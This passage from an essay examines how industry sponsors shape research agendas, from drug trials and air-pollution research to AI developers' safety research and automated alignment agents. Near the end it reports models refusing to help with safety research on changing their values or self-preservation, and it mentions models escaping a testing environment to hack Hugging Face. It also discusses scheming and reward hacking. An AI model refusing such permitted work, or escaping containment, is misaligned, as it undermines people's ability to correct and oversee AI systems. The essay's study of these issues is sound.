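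ALLHAT cost around $130 million. Pfizer, which made amlodipine and doxazosin, contributed part of this, but the institute ran the trial. Critics objected that lisinopril had lowered blood pressure slightly less than the diuretic, chlorthalidone, which could explain some of lisinopril's worse results. Prescriptions for diuretics rose only modestly after the trial, less than its backers had hoped. By 2002 companies had spent years promoting their newer drugs, and nobody had a comparable budget to promote chlorthalidone.

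Trial registries could not have prompted either trial, because they track trials that exist and cannot reveal those that nobody planned.

### The Health Effects Institute

Trials as large as ALLHAT are too expensive to run for every neglected question. Another approach is to take an industry's money but let someone else decide how to spend it. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and engine makers pay for its core work, usually in equal shares. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

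The institute plans its research about five years at a time, after consulting the agency, the companies, environmental groups and scientists. A research committee turns the plan into specific questions, invites proposals and recommends which to fund. When a study is finished, a separate review committee, which had no part in choosing or overseeing it, writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the report. The institute commits to publishing results regardless of which sponsor they favor, and takes no position on regulation.

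The institute differs from the Council for Tobacco Research most importantly because its two sponsors want different things. Car makers would generally prefer to hear that exhaust is harmless, while a regulator needs to know if it is harmful. The institute also sets many of its research questions itself, whereas the council mostly waited for scientists to propose their own.

The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them for strict new limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, so they let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis instead. In 2000 the new team reported that the data were sound and that it could reproduce the main findings, which went against the interests of the companies that provided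 half the institute's funding. It also found complications, including a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide.

This is good evidence that the institute can publish findings a sponsor dislikes, but weaker evidence that it can set its agenda independently, because by then everybody involved wanted the reanalysis. Both sponsors comment on the research plan and either could stop paying, so a question that neither wants to raise might never reach the committee. The joint arrangement also didn't persuade everyone. In 2013 a Republican-controlled US House committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same two studies.

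### Questions from patients and clinicians

The James Lind Alliance, which began in Britain in 2004, sets research priorities without sponsors. Each of its partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians surveys a wider group about what they want research to answer, merges similar questions, and removes those that existing reviews show have already been answered. A second survey produces a shortlist. At a final workshop, patients and clinicians discuss the shortlist in small groups and agree on a top ten. People who work for drug companies can't take part in the ranking.

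This method can reveal that a study is missing, which referees and registries can't. Patients with irregular heartbeats in 1985 would probably have cared more about survival than about how steady their hearts looked on a monitor. But the alliance can only recommend. Public funders in Britain use its lists, but Crowe and colleagues found a mismatch between patients' priorities and registered trials, which suggests that a list alone doesn't change what gets studied. The results also depend on who answers the surveys. Because each partnership starts from an illness or a type of care, the method is less suited to finding out whether a product makes healthy people ill.

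### Refusing tobacco money

Some journals have gone further and refused papers that tobacco companies paid for. The American Thoracic Society's journals did so in the 1990s, *PLoS Medicine* followed in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several of its sister journals in 2013. One scientific society responded with a position statement, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004), after two posters at its 2004 meeting in Kentucky acknowledged money from Philip Morris.

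The *BMJ*'s own editors had argued in 1996 that journals should drop such bans. The case against them is strong. A journal is supposed to judge a study by its methods, and a ban rejects good work along with bad. Publication also exposes a study to critics, as eventually happened with the 16 Cities Study. A journal that bans tobacco-funded research has to explain why it still accepts papers from drug companies, some of which have hidden results too. A ban also depends on honest disclosure, so it falls hardest on authors who admit where their money came from.

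Universities have also disagreed about whether to ban tobacco funding. According to Callender, Harvard's school of public health banned it in 2002 and its medical school in 2004, but a faculty body at the University of California rejected a ban by 43 votes to 4 in 2007, citing academic freedom. Callender thinks bans are permissible. In his view, scholars can't use academic freedom to defend taking money from organisations that spread disinformation, because this undermines the purpose of that freedom.

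His argument for a ban is more convincing for university grants than for journals. Refusing a grant stops a sponsor from building up the researchers it prefers, which is how its money caused harm in the simulation. Rejecting a finished paper does this only indirectly, by making the sponsor's money less useful to a researcher's career, and it deprives readers of a study that may be sound. Neither kind of ban pays for the research that the sponsor avoided.

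### How little anyone has tested

Graham and colleagues screened 6,385 articles for evidence on policies meant to limit drug and device companies' influence on research. They found 81 relevant papers, nearly all about disclosure. Of these, 34 included surveys of which institutions had a policy, and only 16 examined the effects of policies. The reviewers conclude that disclosure is not particularly effective against bias, and they want no more surveys.

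Their search left out research on tobacco and food and used terms such as "conflict of interest", so it would probably have missed studies of bodies like the Health Effects Institute. But research on institutions' own conflicts is also thin. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) found 48 publications about such conflicts at hospitals, universities and similar bodies. Of these, 45 recommended ways to manage the conflicts, but few of the empirical ones went beyond describing cases.

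Graham and colleagues suggest that more countries could copy Italy, which taxes drug companies to pay for research in the public interest. Such a tax could pay for trials like CATIE without giving the companies any say in the research question. Graham and colleagues also call for research on whether such schemes work.

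## Do AI developers shape which questions about AI are studied?

AI developers influence which questions other people can study, because they hold the most capable models and the records of how customers use them. They also employ many leading researchers and decide what those researchers may publish. It is much less clear that commercial interest explains the developers' own choice of topics, since universities neglect many of the same questions and developers publish some research that makes their products look bad.

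People compared the technology industry with tobacco before chatbots became popular. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that big technology companies funded academics for some of the same reasons as cigarette makers: to look responsible, to influence what scientists planned to study, and to find academics who might be useful to them. Their paper was mainly about university funding. Company laboratories have since become so prominent that researchers now also compare what companies and universities publish.

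### Counting the papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025 and came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

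To find the papers on safety and reliability, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "oversight", which cut the sample roughly in half. They then used a small OpenAI language model to check whether each remaining paper belonged. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model also sorted these papers into eight categories. The two most important here are alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Another covers what happens once a product is on the market, such as whether it manipulates its users.

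Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, work they mostly do before releasing a model. They gave less attention to bias, which universities continued to study. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), attributes the shift to both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

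The companies' choices matter because other researchers read their work. Strauss and colleagues counted 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, after splitting the credit for papers with authors at several institutions. The company papers had 119,845 citations, about 78 each, and the university papers had 78,858, about 22 each. A question that companies take up is therefore likely to get noticed, though citations don't show that anyone changed topic to follow the companies.

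The categories overlap, but each paper could go into only one. Papers on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, ended up under alignment and other headings, although this habit mainly matters once people are using the product. The sample ends in March 2025, a long time ago in this field. It also leaves out system cards, the reports in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks, so it misses some of what companies publish about their own products.

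### A gap on both sides

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for words associated with high-stakes uses and risks. They found matches in only 4% of company papers and conclude that companies "severely neglect" these areas. But only 6% of university papers matched, so working for a company can't explain most of the shortage.

The difference also varies by subject. Dividing their counts by each group's total gives the number of papers per 1,000:

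| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive features | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote relatively little about medicine and misinformation, but the share of their papers about errors was twice that of universities. The reason could well be commercial, because customers notice errors and complain. But the two groups hardly differed on persuasion and addictive features, where the difference should be clearest if companies were simply avoiding embarrassing subjects. That comparison is based on only six company papers and 16 university papers, none of which dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

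The keyword search is also rough. The medical keywords included "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home. It also caught papers that were not about risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability research. The 4% and 6% figures are therefore estimates of how often researchers mention these subjects, and a poor guide to how often they study the risks.

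### Who can see what users do

Companies' control of data may partly explain why universities neglect the same subjects as companies do. To study whether long conversations with a chatbot make lonely people lonelier, a researcher needs to see the conversations and find out what happened to the people. The developer has the conversations, along with reports of failures and the data it used to adjust the model.

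Without the developer's help, outsiders can still put thousands of medical questions to a commercial model and check the answers, download a model such as Llama or DeepSeek and experiment on it, or recruit volunteers and watch them use a chatbot. But they can't see what millions of ordinary users asked, or how often the model gave those users bad advice. So even if no sponsor turns down a grant application, university researchers can produce many sound studies of how models answer test questions while knowing little about the effects on users.

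Research on social media has had this problem for longer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviews how technology companies influence the science of their own products. Cailin O'Connor also co-wrote *Industrial Distraction*. Most of the paper's cases concern Meta and X, so they apply to AI developers mainly by analogy, although Meta and Google also develop AI.

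Some of what Bak-Coleman and colleagues report about access to data is well documented. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms. X ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. After they had published several papers, the data turned out to be missing many users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no indication that the omission was deliberate.

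A more recent project shows how restricted access to data can narrow what outside researchers study. Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data about its teenage users, in a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The laboratories may not ask for the specific posts that the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's own researchers had found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Privacy may be a good reason for the restriction, since the users are minors, but it means that the four laboratories can't check that finding or find out whether such posts do harm, even if they do excellent work on time spent online and mood.

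Tobacco and food companies never had this much control. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) point out that academics studying other industries can often generate their own data. Anyone can buy a can of soda and test it. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers access to data. But according to early findings that Heiss and Freiling cite, many platforms have interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons.

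### Collaboration on the company's terms

In 2020 Meta worked with a group of academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. As precautions, the academics registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance and had an independent observer report on the project. The studies found that changing the platforms' algorithms altered what people saw but had little effect on their political attitudes. Meta publicised this as evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation.

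Meta had to approve every experimental design, though, and the observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. If the ordinary feed contained less harmful content than usual, comparing it with an altered feed could make the algorithm look less harmful than it normally was. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting a factory with air filters only while somebody measures its pollution. Their analogy suggests that Meta meant to influence the results, but they don't document that motive, and a platform had good reason to remove inflammatory posts around an election anyway.

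They also compare the statistical standards in different studies. Meta's researchers once accepted a 10% risk of a false positive when they reported benefits to well-being. In the election project, researchers found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The raw p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after they corrected for testing many outcomes, so they treated the result as not significant, though it would have passed the 10% threshold. The comparison is fair, but the well-being study dates from 2010 and the election result from 2024. Social scientists became much stricter in between, and correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the later researchers shouldn't be faulted for it.

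### Money and computing power

Grants and fellowships are the most familiar way to influence a research agenda. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. They infer that many researchers don't disclose their funding. This is plausible, and they found individual examples, but comparing the number of recipients with the number of papers can't show how common nondisclosure is, because some recipients may have published nothing that needed a declaration.

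Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. These studies examine how users behave rather than how the platform decides what to show them. They resemble gambling studies that look for the causes of addiction in gamblers and not in slot machines. It is hard to say how much the companies' money caused this focus on users, because outside researchers had data on users but almost none on the algorithms. Many would probably have studied users even without a grant.

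Companies can also outspend everybody else. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for studying misinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's research budget has nothing to do with the company's effects on people, but about 0.15% of it would match an average year of those grants.

In AI, much of this money buys computing power. A university team can test a finished model fairly cheaply, but it usually can't afford to train a large model twice to see what difference one change in training makes. So it is mostly developers, or academics who get computing time from them, who study such questions. This would be true even if the companies didn't care what the answers were.

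### Permission to publish

Scientists at technology companies generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. In one dispute over such research, four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

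Deleting evidence is concealment, but advising researchers not to collect it is much closer to agenda-shaping, because there is no result to hide. From this and earlier leaks, Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer that companies have suppressed much more research. They may be right, but leaks are a poor basis for estimating how much was suppressed, because employees are more likely to leak documents about misconduct than about ordinary work.

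They make a similar argument about a study in which Facebook employees reported that banning several hate groups had reduced hate speech. They know of no Facebook paper about a measure that failed, and think it more likely that the company tried several measures and published the one that worked. That would be unsurprising, but they present it as their own judgement, and outsiders have no list of the company's experiments to check it against.

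AI developers have had similar disputes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said she had resigned.

In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible damage to the economy, including job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other team member had also left. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarises OpenAI's reply that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research to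 cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, urged the company to lead responsibly and take responsibility for outcomes.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can study more topics and still be slower to publish discouraging results. Cunningham's message is good evidence of how the work felt to one experienced researcher, but much of the other evidence comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has published a list of the studies that OpenAI held back. If staff learn that a certain kind of result is hard to publish, they will probably stop proposing studies that might produce it. Concealment would then shape which questions are studied, and that is much harder to detect than the withholding of finished results.

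Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 made a more serious accusation. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on monitoring the company's models, and Balesni said he believed they were fired for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers also worried about a "chilling" effect on colleagues, and staff who believe their account may become more careful even if the company's version is correct.

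Dozens of employees at Google DeepMind in London joined a discussion about contracts that forbid them to disparage the company, and one told the *Washington Post* that the aim was to intimidate people, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that developers have also sought control over what outside evaluators working inside their companies can publish, because they fear losing trade secrets.

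Companies can change priorities without restricting anyone's speech. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team and moved its staff to other groups, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2026 Google decided to move about 90 people who work on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). A reorganisation may have ordinary administrative reasons, so it is weak evidence that a company is steering research unless the team's work also changes.

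### Research that hurts the developer

Developers also publish findings that are bad for them. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models tend to prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a better one that doesn't, probably because the people who rate answers during training prefer it too. This is a criticism of a training method that helped make chatbots successful. Anthropic has also reported that people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of universities' papers.

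Funding research that produces damaging findings doesn't rule out agenda-shaping, since the Council for Tobacco Research did that too. But the cigarette companies kept telling the public that the dangers of smoking were unproven, while some people who build advanced AI openly warn that it may become impossible to control.

Strauss and colleagues argue that focusing on such warnings of catastrophe puts "speculative future dangers" ahead of harm that products are already doing. But work on controlling models before release is partly about things that have already happened. AFP reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

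Research on catastrophic risk also differs from Coca-Cola's research on exercise, which gave readers another cause to blame for obesity. A study showing that an AI system might escape human control doesn't offer another explanation for a chatbot's bad medical advice, and the danger it describes also comes from the company's own product. Such research could still do harm by taking up researchers' time and the public's attention. It may also flatter the developer a little by implying that its models are extremely powerful.

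Alignment research also has a commercial use, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considered such incentives in an early survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine research approaches, and asked how each might affect a company's reputation, its regulatory burden and the usefulness of its products.

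Three subjects had few or no papers and seemed unlikely to become much more attractive to companies: "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the problem), the safety of several AI systems interacting, and ways of building systems that are safe by design. The survey is now mainly useful as history, but its method is still good because it involves checking what a company would gain from each kind of research before blaming commerce for a gap. IAPS also notes that some safety research should stay unpublished, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it.

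### Steering or specialisation?

Companies might study models before release because only they have access to them, and universities might study bias because they employ more social scientists. Such ordinary specialisation could produce most of the pattern that Strauss and colleagues found. To show commercial steering, researchers would need evidence that specialisation doesn't also explain.

The most direct evidence would be a list of the studies a company's researchers proposed, with managers' reasons for turning some down. If managers mostly rejected projects that outsiders could do just as well, that would suggest specialisation. If they rejected projects that threatened sales, even when only the company had the data, specialisation would be a poor explanation. A register of completed internal studies would instead show whether unfavourable results are less likely to be made public. Bak-Coleman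 and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose at least which experiments they run, as drug companies must.

Researchers could also track scientists who move between universities and AI companies, as many do. If their topics shift soon after they join a company and shift back when they leave, the employer is probably part of the reason. But people also change jobs because their interests have changed, so researchers would need to study the timing carefully.

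In the antipsychotic trials, the winning drug tended to change with the sponsor. AI research can also be compared across companies that make money in different ways. A company that sells no advertising has little reason to avoid studying how advertisements affect a chatbot's answers. If such companies published this work and companies that sell advertising did not, although both had the staff and data, commercial interest would be the more likely explanation.

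Better access to data would test whether a lack of it explains the universities' gap. A developer could let independent researchers study its conversation records, with protection for users' privacy, without choosing the researchers or approving their questions. If many of them then began studying medical advice, persuasion and dependence on chatbots, a lack of data had probably stopped them before. If few did, the cause would more likely be universities' own habits and funding. Heiss and Freiling want systematic reviews that compare the topics and results of social media studies with and without industry ties. The same comparison would be useful for AI research, provided that authors disclose those ties.

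## What happens to the research agenda when AI systems choose the questions?

AI systems already do much of the research at the companies that build them, but people still seem to choose most of the questions. The research agenda can still narrow, because AI systems are easiest to use on questions whose answers a computer can score, and copies of one model tend to approach a question in the same way. Some models have also refused to help with safety research because of its aim, though two newer ones hardly ever refused.

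### How much research AI systems direct

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

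Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. METR, an independent evaluator, has since looked at AI's role in research inside Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Globaia, summarising the assessment, reports that AI speeds up research there mainly by helping researchers, and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

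On Epoch's scale, AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. An engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing. If Claude then plans the experiments, runs them and writes up the answer, it has led the work, even though the engineer chose the question. So the 26% doesn't measure how much of the research agenda Claude sets.

Other evidence suggests that people still make most of the choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Most of these users were probably not doing research, though, and the sessions ended in April.

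After choosing a question, researchers make many smaller choices about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's proposed next step with the one a human researcher had taken at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favoured Claude somewhat, because it used moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. Still, a project can end up on quite a different question after fifty such steps without anyone deciding to change it.

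The results appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. According to gentic.news, the company thought that people were still better than AI systems at judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. That assessment is now six months old and may be out of date, given the current pace of AI development.

### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

Developers hope to automate alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Today's AI agents and human researchers would study whether a more capable successor is safe. If they concluded that it was, developers would use it to assess the next one.

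Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which draws on many studies to judge how likely the new system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues use "safe" to mean only that the system is not scheming, where scheming means pursuing a hidden objective. They also assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. Even so, they argue, the assessment could be badly wrong when every study behind it is correct.

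They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the new system is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose an assessor starts by thinking the system is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.1%.

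But suppose that, even after reading the papers, the assessor should give the shared theory a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results have no bearing on scheming, and the probability of scheming is still 50%. If it is right, the probability is 0.1%. The overall probability is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%, which is a hundred times what the assessor thought. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure. A good test of the theory might change it a lot, but somebody would have to decide to run one.

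Human researchers share theories, methods and fashions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be more closely correlated, because the agents may share training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). If one copy of a model tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, the other copies probably will too. Agents trained against the same reward model, a system that scores their answers during training, will also inherit its biases. A hundred papers by copies of one model could therefore provide far less independent evidence than a hundred papers from different human laboratories.

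An assessor who knew all of these links could correct for them. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but a group of papers can be linked even when no two are correlated. An assessor could also ask an agent to pick the few most important papers. That makes the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion then depends on whether the agent picked the right ones.

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on measuring safety and combining evidence, but in a footnote they also discuss steering a body of research, which involves deciding whether each line of research is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They count this among the important tasks that have no clear test of success and on which they think human judgement is systematically flawed. As an example of poor scientific judgement, they note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted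 the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, without good evidence.

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because of new experiments and Einstein's special relativity. But an AI developer could rely on a mistaken assessment and release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

The aether shows that people can steer research badly, which is also a reason to want help from AI. But it is hard to know whether that help is any good. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents may learn to propose research plans that people find convincing, and nobody has an answer key for which plans were right. In the later stages that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents propose the research directions and people act much like a funding body. The tobacco council's scientific advisers were in much the same position, since they could rank only the proposals they received.

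### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has already automated some alignment research. In one 2026 project, Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week, according to gentic.news. In a larger study that followed in August (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults in AI models to fix, including sycophancy, deception and making claims that a source doesn't support.

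The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they tried to fix were much smaller. For each fault, other agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted its code to an automated monitor that checked for rule-breaking. If the monitor approved the code, the researcher trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. All five could see one another's results before they tried again.

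The score was based on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical result. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, had closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so the agents had to improve on all of them.

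Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly persisted on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

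Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because they could learn from their failures while the people couldn't revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

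Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true of methods, but the agents decided only how to fix faults that people already knew how to measure. People had picked the ten faults, partly because they were widely studied, as well as the benchmarks and small models with plenty of room for improvement.

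### The pull of a measurable answer

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise when a fault has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Faults that appear only after a model has worked on a task for days are also a problem, because each test takes too long for the agents to try hundreds of ideas.

Automation could therefore change the agenda a great deal even if the agents never choose a topic. Suppose a laboratory divides its effort equally between ten safety questions, five of which have benchmarks. It then brings in agents that do a hundred times as much work on those five as its staff did, while the staff carry on as before with the others. The share of the laboratory's effort that goes to the questions without benchmarks falls from half to about 1%, and very little of what it publishes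 will be about them.

This needn't do any harm. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, whereas Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150, so a laboratory could leave the measurable faults to agents and move its staff to the others. Chen and colleagues favour something like this division of labour, with people choosing or building the benchmarks. A person who writes a good benchmark for a neglected fault could start hundreds of experiments. But Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of AI research to pressure people to review it quickly, which could use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

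A benchmark is also only a stand-in for how a model will behave in use, much as heart rhythm was a stand-in for survival. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with the unseen benchmarks and simulated conversations. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but gave no extra credit for preserving them. On a test of following instructions, the models trained with the winning methods did worse than the originals for all ten faults, and for five of the faults the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, and suggest that the agents gave up a little of the models' ability to follow instructions, which didn't count towards the agents' score.

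The problem could get worse if agents start to design the benchmarks too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent's benchmark would carry over into all later research that tries to improve on it.

### Does AI make research narrower?

Evidence from other sciences is mixed on whether AI narrows research. Hao and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) studied 41.3 million papers and linked the use of AI to a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, moved basic research towards less-studied proteins.

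The two findings are compatible. Many AI methods need a lot of data, so they are most useful on topics that researchers have already studied heavily. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicted the shapes of many proteins that nobody had examined in the laboratory. These predictions probably helped scientists start work on neglected proteins more than they helped them continue work on famous ones. If so, an AI tool's effect on the breadth of research depends largely on which questions it makes easier to study.

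Hao and colleagues found a correlation, and scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. The narrowing was also fairly small, at less than 5%. In both studies people chose the topics and used AI as a tool, so neither can show what would happen if AI systems chose them.

Chen and colleagues come closer, because their agents came up with their own methods. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the experiments, and for some faults nearly all the methods used the same idea. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach taken from an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

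Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into families and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every method belongs to one family and highest when the methods are spread evenly across families. Variety stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, as the agents' scores rose, and wider exploration wasn't associated with better scores.

The shared weights may not fully explain this agreement, because the agents also read the same survey of earlier research and saw one another's results. Chen and colleagues attribute the agreement to the dominant literature, and human researchers who all started from the same review might well converge too. In the work on sycophancy, removing either the survey or the shared results seemed to lower the agents' scores, though Chen and colleagues tested each change only once. Sharing a survey and results may therefore help agents make progress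 on a question but also make their work more alike.

The agents could be pushed out of their habits. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if another language model rated it as sufficiently novel. These were the novelty scores of the winning methods and the human ideas:

| Fault | Agents, usual rules | Agents, novelty required | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | 36 |
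| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | 41 |

Under the usual rules, the agents' winning methods were about as novel as the human ideas, and when the rules required novelty, the winning methods were much more novel. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A language model assigned the scores, which cover only two faults. The scores also measure how unusual a method is, but a field could use many different methods and still leave out an important question.

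### Models that refused the work

An AI system can also affect the agenda by declining to help with a study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, varying the aim of the research, the type of work, whether it concerned the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a person.

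Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. The aim of the research mattered most. Both models refused far more often when the aim was, for example, to change a model's values or reduce its efforts to preserve itself than when it was to improve the model's mathematics. Whether the research was on the model itself or another model made no overall difference. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

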